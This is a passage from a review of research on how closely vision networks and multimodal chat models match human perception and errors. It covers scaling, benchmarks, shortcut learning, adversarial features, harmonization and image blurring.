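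The classes a network is trained to distinguish also affect how closely it matches human vision. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares AlexNet-style networks trained to sort images into 2 to 64 broad classes with one trained on the usual 1,000. Coarse training produced representations closer to those of the human visual system and to people's similarity judgments. Reducing the 1,000-class network's representation to a few dimensions didn't produce the same alignment, so having fewer dimensions alone doesn't explain the advantage.

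The network that best matched macaque V1 was untrained. This agrees with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that training improves networks' match to the earliest visual areas least, and it is another reason not to take a high V1 score as a sign that a network has learned to see as primates do.

### Which images small and large networks miss

None of these studies compares small and large networks' errors image by image. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) made this comparison in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, using very small networks of the kind that run on microcontrollers. They trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, varying only the width within each of two CNN families and repeating every size with five random starts.

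In the simpler family, the smallest network has 22,000 parameters and gets 58.3% of the test images wrong. The largest has 4.7 million and gets 24.7% wrong. Alnemari and colleagues measured how far their errors overlap with the Jaccard index:

J = images both networks miss / images at least one network misses

The index was 0.35, and they conclude that shrinking a network changes which images it gets wrong, not just how many. The conclusion is correct, but 0.35 makes the change sound larger than it is because the smaller network makes over twice as many errors. Even if it missed every image the larger one misses, the index would be only 0.42. If the two networks' errors were independent, it would be 0.21.

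Of the 10,000 test images, the smallest network misses about 5,830 and the largest about 2,470. An index of 0.35 means that the two networks miss about 2,150 of the same images. The larger network corrects about 3,680 of the smaller one's errors and makes about 320 new ones. Around 87% of its errors are on images that the smaller network also misses. Their error consistency (kappa) is about 0.26, and the maximum possible given their difference in accuracy is about 0.38.

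Some of the new errors are probably due to chance. The errors of two copies of the smallest network that differ only in their random starting weights have a Jaccard index of 0.70, so about 17% of each copy's errors are on images the other gets right. The 320 new errors are therefore weak evidence that larger networks fail differently.

Alnemari and colleagues also found that two networks with different architectures but similar sizes made errors that were more alike than those of two networks with the same architecture but different sizes. They take this to mean that size affects errors more than architecture does. But networks of similar size also tend to have similar accuracy, which by itself allows their errors to overlap more.

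In the simpler family, accuracy rose more with size on the five hardest categories (from 10% to 53%) than on the five easiest (from 78% to 94%). The hardest categories included boys and girls, maples and oaks, and leopards and tigers. People might also confuse some of these in pictures only 32 pixels wide, but the study includes no human answers.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that size radically changes errors. It uses small networks to predict how changes in the training set will affect a large network's loss on particular test images. On ImageNet, predictions from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target scored 0.19, almost as good as the 0.21 from networks of the target's own size. Both scores are low, so the method captures only part of what determines a network's answers. The training images that most helped or harmed performance on a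 given test image were also largely the same across network sizes.

The larger network misses a few hundred images that the smaller one gets right, and its alignment with humans depends on whether people find those images easy. If they do, a larger network could make far fewer errors overall while a growing share of those errors look strange to people. Testing this would require networks that differ only in size and human answers to the same images.

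## Vision-language models

A chat model that accepts pictures contains one network for images and another for text. Developers often release such a model in several sizes, but the larger versions mostly have a larger language model and almost the same image network, as Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*. Comparing the sizes therefore mainly tests the effect of scaling the language model.

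Most recent tests measure whether models do worse than people. Only a few compare model errors with human errors, which would show whether models go wrong in ways that people don't. If people pass a test almost perfectly, any error a model makes is one that people avoid, but people make too few errors for a comparison.

### How a chat model processes a picture

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) outline the usual design in *Grid2Matrix*. An image encoder, commonly a vision transformer, turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A connecting module converts these lists into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes in the converted patches and the user's question, and produces the answer piece by piece. In the simplest version, the connecting module is a single learned matrix, W:

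hᵢ = W zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the encoder's output for patch i, and hᵢ is what the language model receives. A 512 by 512 pixel picture cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 1,024 of these lists. Some modules also merge neighbouring patches, which shortens the input but may lose detail. The companies behind GPT, Gemini and Claude don't publish the designs of their leading models, so it is only an assumption that those models work this way.

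A classifier computes its label directly from the features of the image. In a chat model, the language model can introduce two further kinds of error. It may fail to report a detail that the encoder represented correctly. It may also rely on what it learned from text, such as that cats have four legs, and answer "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged cat in a picture has. Classifiers learn associations too, for example between objects and backgrounds, but only from pictures.

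### A decade of describing pictures

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, July 2026) compares nine models from 2017 to 2025. Four are older captioning systems that rely on a CNN to find the objects in a picture. The other five are chat models, from GPT-4 and the first Gemini to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

The researchers used 200 images. They drew half at random from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. These images show people doing simple things or no people at all. The other half were film stills that research assistants picked because understanding them takes some reasoning about social behaviour. In one still, a boy laughs and yelps with pain as a nurse vaccinates him. The 2017 system mentioned only a boy in a baseball hat and a man, while an OpenAI model from 2024 described the injection and the boy's reaction.

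Twenty people described each image, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the standard. The researchers scored the remaining descriptions by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating its cosine similarity to the standard. The older systems did about as well as the lowest-ranked human descriptions on the everyday photographs and clearly worse on the film stills. All five chat models came close to the top-ranked human descriptions on both sets. They did about as well on another 100 images that had never been online, so they can't simply have memorised the films.

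The researchers also sorted the errors into five types. The last column gives the average similarity to the standard for descriptions with each type of error. Descriptions without errors averaged 0.71.

| Error | What the model does | Change from 2017 to 2025 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Misses a relevant object | Common on film stills in older systems, rare in chat models | 0.405 |
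| Recognition | Mistakes one object for another | Declined on film stills, low throughout on photographs | 0.411 |
| Hallucination | Mentions an object that isn't there | Common on film stills in older systems, very rare in chat models | 0.381 |
| Scene understanding | Recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | More common on film stills in older systems, rare in chat models | 0.467 |
| Spatial dependence | Relies on different parts of the image from people | Declined on film stills but persists, flat on photographs | 0.560 |

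The researchers sorted errors differently depending on the type of model. For the older systems, they checked which objects the CNN had found. For the chat models, they asked questions, such as whether a person by the wall was holding something. A question this specific could help a model find an object it had missed, and the error would then count as a scene-understanding error. This hardly affects the overall trend, because both types of error became rare.

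The first four types of error concern whether models do worse than people, and only spatial dependence concerns whether they work differently. To measure it, the researchers covered a third of the image at a time, in three positions, and recorded how much each mask changed the descriptions that people and models gave. They then correlated a model's three values with those for people, and counted an error if the correlation was more than two standard deviations below the average correlation between people.

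A correlation between two sets of three numbers is very noisy, so some of these errors may be due to chance. That might also explain why the rate of these errors on the everyday photographs hardly changed in eight years. On film stills, newer models relied on regions more like those people use, whereas Serre's group found the opposite trend for recent image classifiers on its ClickMe maps. But describing a film scene and naming an object are different tasks, and people may need different parts of the picture for each.

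### Sizes within one family

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested 20 models on ten kinds of task that children of six or seven can do, such as reading a clock, following a tangled line or choosing the missing jigsaw piece. Each kind had 50 multiple-choice questions. Three children averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 67.3 and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 40.1. Three families of open models scored as follows.

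| Family | Parameters (billions) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4, 8, 30 | 34.3, 38.6, 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4, 8, 14, 38 | 31.7, 30.3, 34.1, 33.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 8, 72, 110 | 23.8, 30.1, 29.8 |

Wang and colleagues call this a scaling paradox. They suggest that a powerful language model over-interprets a simple picture and adds plausible details that aren't there. But Qwen3-VL's score fell only 2.3 points between the 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions, and the standard error of a single score on 500 questions is about two points. The 30-billion version is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at each step, so it isn't just an enlarged copy of the other two. In all three families the largest model beat the smallest. These open models did far worse than children at every size and improved little with size, but the results don't show that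 increasing their size made them worse.

In *Grid2Matrix* (April 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested models on a task with almost no semantic content. The model receives a picture of a grid of coloured squares and a key that gives each colour a number, and must write out the numbers in order. With three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of the 6 × 6 grids without a mistake, but none of the 9 × 9 grids. Gemini 3 Flash copied 97.3% of the 9 × 9 grids and 69.7% of the 12 × 12 grids without a mistake, but none of the 20 × 20 grids.

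To find where the information gets lost, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to read the grid from the encoder's output. On 12 × 12 grids, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave the right number for 35% of the squares, hardly better than guessing (33%), but a probe on its encoder got every square right even on 32 × 32 grids. They call this gap digital agnosia, after a neurological condition in which people can't recognise what they see even though their eyes work normally.

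The probe's task was easier, though, because it had been trained on grids, while the chat model had to do the task without such training and write up to a thousand numbers in sequence. The open models made more mistakes towards the right and the bottom of the grid, as if they had lost track of their position. Some of the gap may therefore come from the length of the written answer rather than from difficulty in using the encoder's output.

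The same experiment separates the two kinds of growth better than KidVis does. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL use the same type of 400-million-parameter encoder, but the larger version copied grids much more accurately. The improvement must have come mainly from the language model, which is evidence against the idea that a more powerful language model interferes. In InternVL3.5, the encoder grows too, from 300 million parameters in the 14-billion-parameter version to 6 billion in the 38-billion-parameter version. Probe accuracy on 48 × 48 grids rose slightly, from 98.75% to 100%, but the full model's accuracy on the squares of a 12 × 12 grid fell from 46% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the language model couldn't use the encoder's richer output.

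These results don't include human scores. A patient person could surely copy a 9 × 9 grid, but many people would lose their place on a 20 × 20 one. On dense grids, the probes made more mistakes on squares that straddled the boundary between two of the encoder's patches, a pattern that probably has no human counterpart.

Anvekar and colleagues tested three families of open models from 2025 on faces and printed words. In the first task, the model had to pick the altered version of a face from four pictures. In the second, it had to say where in a 2 × 2 grid a given face appeared. In the third, it received boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth in one photograph and had to place them in an altered version. An image generator made the "stylised" pictures by changing a photograph's appearance but keeping its layout. The table gives the face results for two of the families. Guessing would score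 25% on the first two tasks, and the human scores come from two people.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Matching, original | Matching, stylised | Position, original | Position, stylised | Boxes, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3) | 33.7 | 22.6 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7) | 78.2 | 10.0 | 64.8 | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72) | 51.5 | 31.6 | 98.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 24.8 | 25.7 | 45.0 | 28.9 | 61.9 |
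| Gemma 3 (12) | 55.4 | 32.3 | 84.8 | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 78.2 | 43.2 | 71.5 | 31.4 | 25.9 |
| People | 100 | 89.1 | 100 | 87.6 | 81.9 |

Larger models mostly did better on the original faces, with exceptions in both families. Size helped much less on stylised faces, where even the best model did far worse than people. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly matched only 10% of the stylised faces, well below chance, so it must have favoured a wrong answer, perhaps one of the two lookalikes among the options.

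The last column probably gives a misleading impression that larger models got much worse. The stylised picture has the same layout as the original, so a model could score well by repeating the coordinates it had just received, without using the new picture. That would explain how the smallest Qwen model beat the human annotators. On the original photographs, most models' boxes overlapped the correct ones by over 99%, compared with 95.7% for people, which also suggests copying.

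### Failing to see, to report or to know

A model that answers "four" for the five-legged cat may have missed the extra leg or seen it and ignored it. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) separated these possibilities by showing fourteen models finished boards from four games, including noughts and crosses and Connect Four. The models had to name the winner or the loser, either under the usual rule or under its opposite, where, for example, three in a row loses. The boards were the same under both rules, so poor vision can't explain any difference in accuracy.

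The models averaged 67.1% under the usual rule and 52.5% under the opposite one, where guessing would give 50%. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words KAP and POM, accuracy under the opposite rule rose to 63.1%. Telling the models that KAP meant a favourable outcome lowered it to 53.5%. The familiar meaning of winning seems to cause many of these errors, an effect Alam calls semantic fixation. A gap of about ten points remained when the models got the board as text, so much of the problem lies in the language model.

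Model size had no consistent effect. The gap between the two rules was 12.6, 19.2 and 12.8 points in Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In InternVL3.5, the gap shrank steadily as models grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 did better than any open model but still lost 11.6 points under the opposite rule.

Alam also used an earlier test, VLMBias, which contains altered pictures such as animals with an extra leg. The 14 models counted the legs correctly in only 3.6% of the animal pictures, and 93.2% of their answers matched the number the animal normally has. Turning the pictures upside down and asking for the number of "items" instead of legs raised accuracy to 22.2%. So, at least sometimes, the models could extract the right number but didn't give it when the picture and question were familiar.

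It's less clear that these errors are unlike human ones. Alam takes the term "fixation" from psychology, where it describes people who stick to a familiar solution when another would work as well. People who have just learned that three in a row loses would presumably make these errors too, though probably less often. The experiment reveals a cause of the errors, but without human answers to the same boards, it doesn't show whether people make them or whether they do so less often.

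Other wrong answers come from a lack of knowledge. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models from 2024 and 2025 factual questions about pictures, such as where the moth in a photograph lives. They then checked whether the model recognised the moth by asking, in separate questions, whether it was the correct species and whether it was each of three wrong ones. If the model passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the species named. The ranges show how results varied across the four models.

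| Outcome | People, landmarks, logos and paintings (%) | Plants and animals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the subject | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Recognised it, but answered correctly only once it was named | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Recognised it, but answered wrongly even when it was named | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |

The remaining answers, at most 34.9% for the first group of pictures and 20.8% for the second, were correct. Most errors therefore came from missing knowledge rather than failed recognition. The check probably underestimates recognition failures, because confirming a name is easier than producing one. The middle row is the most interesting for model design because it covers cases where a model recognised the subject and had learned the fact, but couldn't retrieve the fact from the picture. The study doesn't compare models with people, and few people could answer questions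 such as where a pale tussock moth lives.

### Models released in 2026

Results for chat models go out of date quickly. *Vision language models are blind* (2024), for example, reports failures in models that developers have since replaced. But newer models also do much worse than people on some simple visual tasks.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested three people and six models on 85 puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate pieces of a figure. The people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved nine puzzles (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 solved two puzzles even without being given the pictures.

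The most recent test, from November 2026, includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,876 short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. They kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, and treated it as solved if at least one of a model's three attempts was right. Astra solved 65.6% and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max 63.9%. Astra did well at telling similar things apart (83.4%) but poorly at counting (27.5%), and no other model counted better.

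The researchers also removed questions that models found easy, which makes the gap look larger than it would on a random sample. Allowing three attempts makes the gap look smaller. Astra counted much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (10.7%), so the weakness may be shrinking, though part of that difference could depend on which models the researchers used for this filtering.

These results are compatible with the near-human descriptions in Murlidaran and Eckstein's study, because a good one-sentence description requires only the main people, objects and events, while counting pieces or copying a grid requires every detail. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that models can often pass standard tests by using a few conspicuous parts of the picture.

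The two newest tests don't compare models' errors with people's, but *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) does. Athreya and Malladi tested 30 chat models and 15 image encoders on 80 silhouettes, using images and human answers that Geirhos and colleagues had collected years earlier. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of these matched people's errors as closely as people match each other's. All four were closed chat models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people had a median error consistency of 78% of the human level.

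Athreya and Malladi's measure is a form of kappa and has the usual ceiling, although they say that accuracy doesn't constrain it. Some of the 30 models may therefore have scored low only because they made so few errors. The same ceiling makes the four high scores more impressive. With only 80 images, the margins of error are wide, so the exact number of models that reached the human level is uncertain.

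The sizes of the closed models are secret, so the study can't show whether scale produced the human-like errors. GPT-5 nano is the smallest of the closed models, but it agreed with people more often than any image encoder did on two other tasks, in which people and models picked the odd one out of three colours or three objects.

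## Proposed causes and the experiments that test them

Companies don't reveal how they trained their closed chat models, so outsiders can't tell why a few of those models make human-like errors. Researchers looking for the cause of misalignment have to work with networks they can alter, changing the training images, objective or architecture and then measuring alignment again.

A change that makes a network more human-like in such experiments may not be undoing whatever made it unlike people, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. To explain a decline with scale, a cause would also have to get stronger as networks or training sets grow, which needs a separate test.

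### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images similar to the training images but fails under different conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. A person would have used shape, but position identified the objects in the training pictures equally well.

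Networks trained on real images can also rely on cues that merely correlate with the label. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a network can learn to detect grass instead of cows. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on its scans. This helped it guess the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. According to Geirhos and colleagues, training favours such cues because the usual classification loss does little to make a network learn other features once a simple cue predicts the label.

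On this account, more data of the same kind won't help much. If cows stand on grass in 90% of a thousand photographs, they will probably do so in about 90% of a million. The theory predicts a decline only if larger networks get a growing share of their accuracy from shortcuts, as may have happened on ImageNet. Later evidence only partly fits the prediction about more data, because models trained on billions of images have a higher shape bias and are better at joining contours. But those images also came from different sources, so the kind of data changed along with the amount.

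Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. People also recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but they depend on context much less than networks do.

The shortcut theory is also partly circular. A cue is a shortcut only relative to the intended rule, which for object recognition is usually the rule people use. Saying that networks differ from people because they learn shortcuts therefore comes close to restating the difference. It becomes an explanation when researchers identify the cue and show that the network fails without it, as with the stars and moons.

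### Training on human feature maps

Serre's group tested whether networks would rely on more human-like cues if training rewarded them for it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* introduced a method called harmonization, which trains a network to classify ImageNet photographs and to match people's feature importance maps at the same time. The loss has three parts:

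L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(m))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here m is the network's gradient map for a photograph and h is the human map from ClickMe. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the comparison covers both fine and coarse layout. The function z rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because only the pattern matters, not its overall strength. The ⁺ sign replaces negative values with zero, which limits the comparison to pixels of above-average importance.

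L_class is the ordinary classification loss. The last term keeps the network's weights, θⱼ, small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each of the two extra terms counts. For photographs without a human map, the researchers left out the map comparison.

Harmonizing the ViT raised its alignment with the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling and its ImageNet accuracy by about 4 points, with no change to its architecture. Harmonized versions of VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0 also became much better aligned when harmonized, but hardly more accurate.

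The higher alignment is unsurprising, because the training directly rewarded it. The higher accuracy shows that a network can have more human-like maps without losing accuracy. But the human maps used in training also gave the networks extra information about where the object was, so the result doesn't show that human-like features are better for classification. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet-50 reached only their usual accuracy when trained with the same recipe without harmonization. They don't report this check for the ViT, so part of its accuracy gain could come from the recipe.

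Tests that the training didn't directly reward are more informative. In the timed test with partly hidden animals, the harmonized ViT followed the human curve closely, although its loss didn't specify how accuracy should change as more of the picture appeared. Serre also reported in his talk that harmonized networks withstood larger adversarial changes than ordinary ones, and that the changes needed to fool them fell more on the regions people had marked. Adversarial training gave more robustness but less of this agreement with people.

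Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks and used them to predict the responses of IT neurons in two monkeys. The harmonized networks had no training on neural data, but they predicted the responses significantly better than the best ordinary network in all three sets of recordings. They conclude that training methods and data matter far more for this mismatch than architecture does.

That conclusion is plausible, but these recordings came from areas that respond strongly to faces, and ClickMe players mostly mark the faces of animals. Harmonization may have improved the predictions by making the networks more sensitive to faces. Recordings from neurons that respond most to other objects would be a better test of whether harmonization makes networks more like the visual cortex in general.

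Harmonization is evidence against the idea that high accuracy forces networks away from human vision. It is less informative about why ordinary networks become misaligned, or about very large networks. Fel and colleagues didn't try it on a model like CLIP because of the cost of training, and they suspect such a model might need more human maps.

### Predictive patterns that people barely notice

Some useful cues may be almost invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack because they rely on such cues. In their definition, a feature is a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two categories labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

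average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A useful feature is robust if it remains positively correlated with the correct label, on average, even after an attacker has made the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A non-robust feature predicts the label in normal photographs, but an attacker can reverse this correlation with a change people hardly notice. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature because both reduce the loss.

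To test this, the researchers built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog very slightly so that an existing network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this for the whole set, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats.

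In one version, each new label was random. In the other, every image of a category got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled cats. A network that relied on the visible object would then consistently mislabel ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy on those photographs in per cent.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
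| Altered, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, same new label for each category | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The networks had evidently learned something from the alterations that was also present in real photographs of the new category. This could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns from similar data. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on an altered set of this kind, the architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by attacks on the original network.

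### Replies to the mislabelled-image experiment

Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the alterations might also contain faint traces of visible features. He found that such features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. The original team answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the version with consistent wrong labels controls for this, because its visible features point to the wrong category. That seems right, so the lower figures in the last row are the better evidence.

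Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from a completely mislabelled set even when the images are unaltered. He sees the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues think this supports their account. Suppose a mediocre network labels a horse on a green background "frog" because many frogs in its training set were on green backgrounds. A second network trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with frogs, which will often give the right answer on real photographs.

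Nakkiran (2019) showed the most important limit on the theory in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered images in ways that fooled one network but rarely fooled others, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% after training on standard attacks. So although some adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data, others exploit faults in one particular network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to rule out the second kind.

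Nakkiran's results also show that hidden patterns don't always influence a network's answers more than visible ones. In the same test with standard attacks, the new network gave the answer suggested by the visible objects in its training set 40.4% of the time, more often than the correct answer (23.7%). With a different limit on the alterations, it gave the correct answer slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%). The experiment establishes that networks can learn hidden patterns, but it is much less certain how much networks rely on them in ordinary photographs.

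He also suggests that networks may become fragile by learning the wrong labels in a training set. He trained a network to separate nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task would withstand enormous changes to the pixels. After one pass through the data, the network was robust too. By the time it had learned nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a tiny change could reverse almost any answer. ImageNet also has wrong labels, so long training might cause some of the fragility of networks trained on it in the same way, though this toy task can't show how much.

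### How alien the hidden patterns are

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the hidden patterns are useful for anything besides learning labels. They built one image set containing mostly robust features and another containing mostly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each by several methods, including diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise from images. They added a simple classifier to each trained network and reported its accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images.

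On a small version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 88.0% of its normal accuracy with robust features and 64.5% with non-robust ones. For diffusion, the figures were 86.1% and 14.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They extracted both kinds of features from networks trained with labels, which may favour that method, but the robust features still worked with both methods. This suggests that the training objective, and not only the amount of data, influences which patterns a network learns.

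They also tested networks trained on the robust set with a stronger attack and found them much less robust than Ilyas and colleagues had reported. This result weakens the claim that removing non-robust features from the images is enough to produce robust networks, but it doesn't affect the mislabelled-image experiment.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the hidden patterns are small parts of features that people also use, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, which would make the patterns less strange than they look. Veerabadran and colleagues' finding that people are slightly sensitive to adversarial changes fits this idea. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats the examples that don't use such features directly as blind spots of individual networks. Explaining adversarial errors therefore probably requires both kinds of cause.

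Of the proposed causes, this one gives perhaps the clearest reason to expect a decline with scale, because a larger network could pick up more weak patterns, making it more accurate and less like people. But networks have become more resistant to attack with larger training sets, even without adversarial training, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. A direct test would be to train networks of different sizes on the mislabelled images and see whether the larger ones make more use of the hidden patterns.

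### Generative classifiers and fine detail

Most classifiers learn to go directly from an image to a label. A generative classifier instead uses a model that has learned to produce images from descriptions, and picks the label under which the given image is most probable. By Bayes' rule:

P(label | image) ∝ P(image | label) · P(label)

Researchers can use an image generator such as Google's Imagen to classify a photograph by adding noise to it and comparing how well the generator removes the noise when given each possible label. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) found that Imagen was unusually human-like at this task, with a shape bias of 99% and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest at the time. They suggested that the generative objective or the noise used in training might be the reason. Some vision scientists think the brain also interprets images using an internal model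 of how they arise, so the result seemed to have implications for human vision.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the other networks receive 224 by 224. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps gradual changes in brightness. The researchers tested this explanation on a version of OpenCLIP, which isn't generative, by either shrinking each test picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it again, or blurring it.

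The blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by their distance d:

weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The best results came with σ = 2.5 pixels. At that strength, a pixel 2.5 pixels away counts 61% as much as the central one, and a pixel 5 pixels away counts 14% as much. The table gives results on the 17 image sets that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2021.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy (%) |
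|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96 | 72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87 | 80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99 | 71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60 | 78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk | 0.35 | 91 | 75 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96 | 72 |

Blurring the images, with no retraining, brought OpenCLIP's error consistency to within 0.06 of the human figure, compared with 0.12 for Imagen. Blurring also helped almost all the other networks the researchers tried. Shrinking the images closed about four-fifths of the gap in shape bias between OpenCLIP and Imagen.

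This shows that a generative objective isn't necessary for human-like results on this benchmark. It doesn't quite prove that shrinking the pictures makes Imagen's results human-like, because the researchers didn't test a version of Imagen that received full-size pictures. But since shrinking can account for most of the advantage, Imagen provides little evidence that generative training is important.

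### What blurring changes

Blurring a network's input images may not make the network itself more human-like. Its weights stay the same, so it hasn't learned to prefer shape. Blurring only removes texture it could have used. Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, which raises the maximum possible error consistency (kappa) with people. Wolff and colleagues calculate that this maximum is 0.674 on this benchmark, at an accuracy of 67%, well above the 0.37 that blurring achieved.

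Matching human accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Imagen already had 71% accuracy and still had lower error consistency than the blurred OpenCLIP. The specific information that the blur removes must matter too.

There is good reason to think that blurring removes the right information. The eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing also filter out detail, and during a brief glimpse people are mainly sensitive to coarse patterns. Wolff and colleagues compared their filter with earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, the viewing time in the benchmark. The blur that best fitted those measurements was about as strong as the blur that gave the highest error consistency. Using the human sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, practically the same as the best blur.

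They also used a training algorithm to search for the best filter, and it found one that mostly kept coarse patterns and reached 0.38. This result is weaker confirmation because they fitted over 12,000 values using fewer than 12,000 images and tested the filter on the same images.

Blurring therefore seems to make the comparison fairer more than it changes how the network recognises objects. The networks had received detail that the human participants probably couldn't use in a fifth of a second, so some of the misalignment in earlier studies came from the viewing conditions. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance allows for this. People can use finer detail when they look for longer, and the same blur might then make a network less like them. The researchers didn't test longer viewing or brain recordings.

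Fine detail is a plausible but untested explanation for the effect of scale. More accurate networks often take larger pictures or cut them into smaller patches, which gives them more detail. If this caused the decline in alignment, blurring should help the most accurate networks most and flatten the trend. Wolff and colleagues found blurring especially effective in OpenCLIP models with small patches, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size or accuracy.

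### Training on human similarity judgments

Harmonization trains networks on which pixels matter to people, but researchers can also train them on which objects people consider alike. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., *Nature*, 2025) starts from the premise that conventionally trained networks capture only some of the levels at which people organise objects. For example, a network may represent two breeds of dog as similar without capturing the broader ways people group animals and separate them from tools.

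Human judgments are too scarce to train a large model from scratch, so the researchers first adjusted an image–text model's representations to fit people's odd-one-out choices. They then used this model as a teacher to pick the odd one out in a much larger set of picture triplets that no person had judged. Finally, they trained other large vision models further to match the teacher's similarities between pictures.

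The resulting models matched people's judgments more closely on a range of similarity tasks, including new judgments covering both fine and broad distinctions. They also matched people's uncertainty more closely, learned new categories better from a few examples, and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image. Unlike harmonization, this method has worked on large pretrained models, so size alone doesn't prevent a network from acquiring more human-like similarities.

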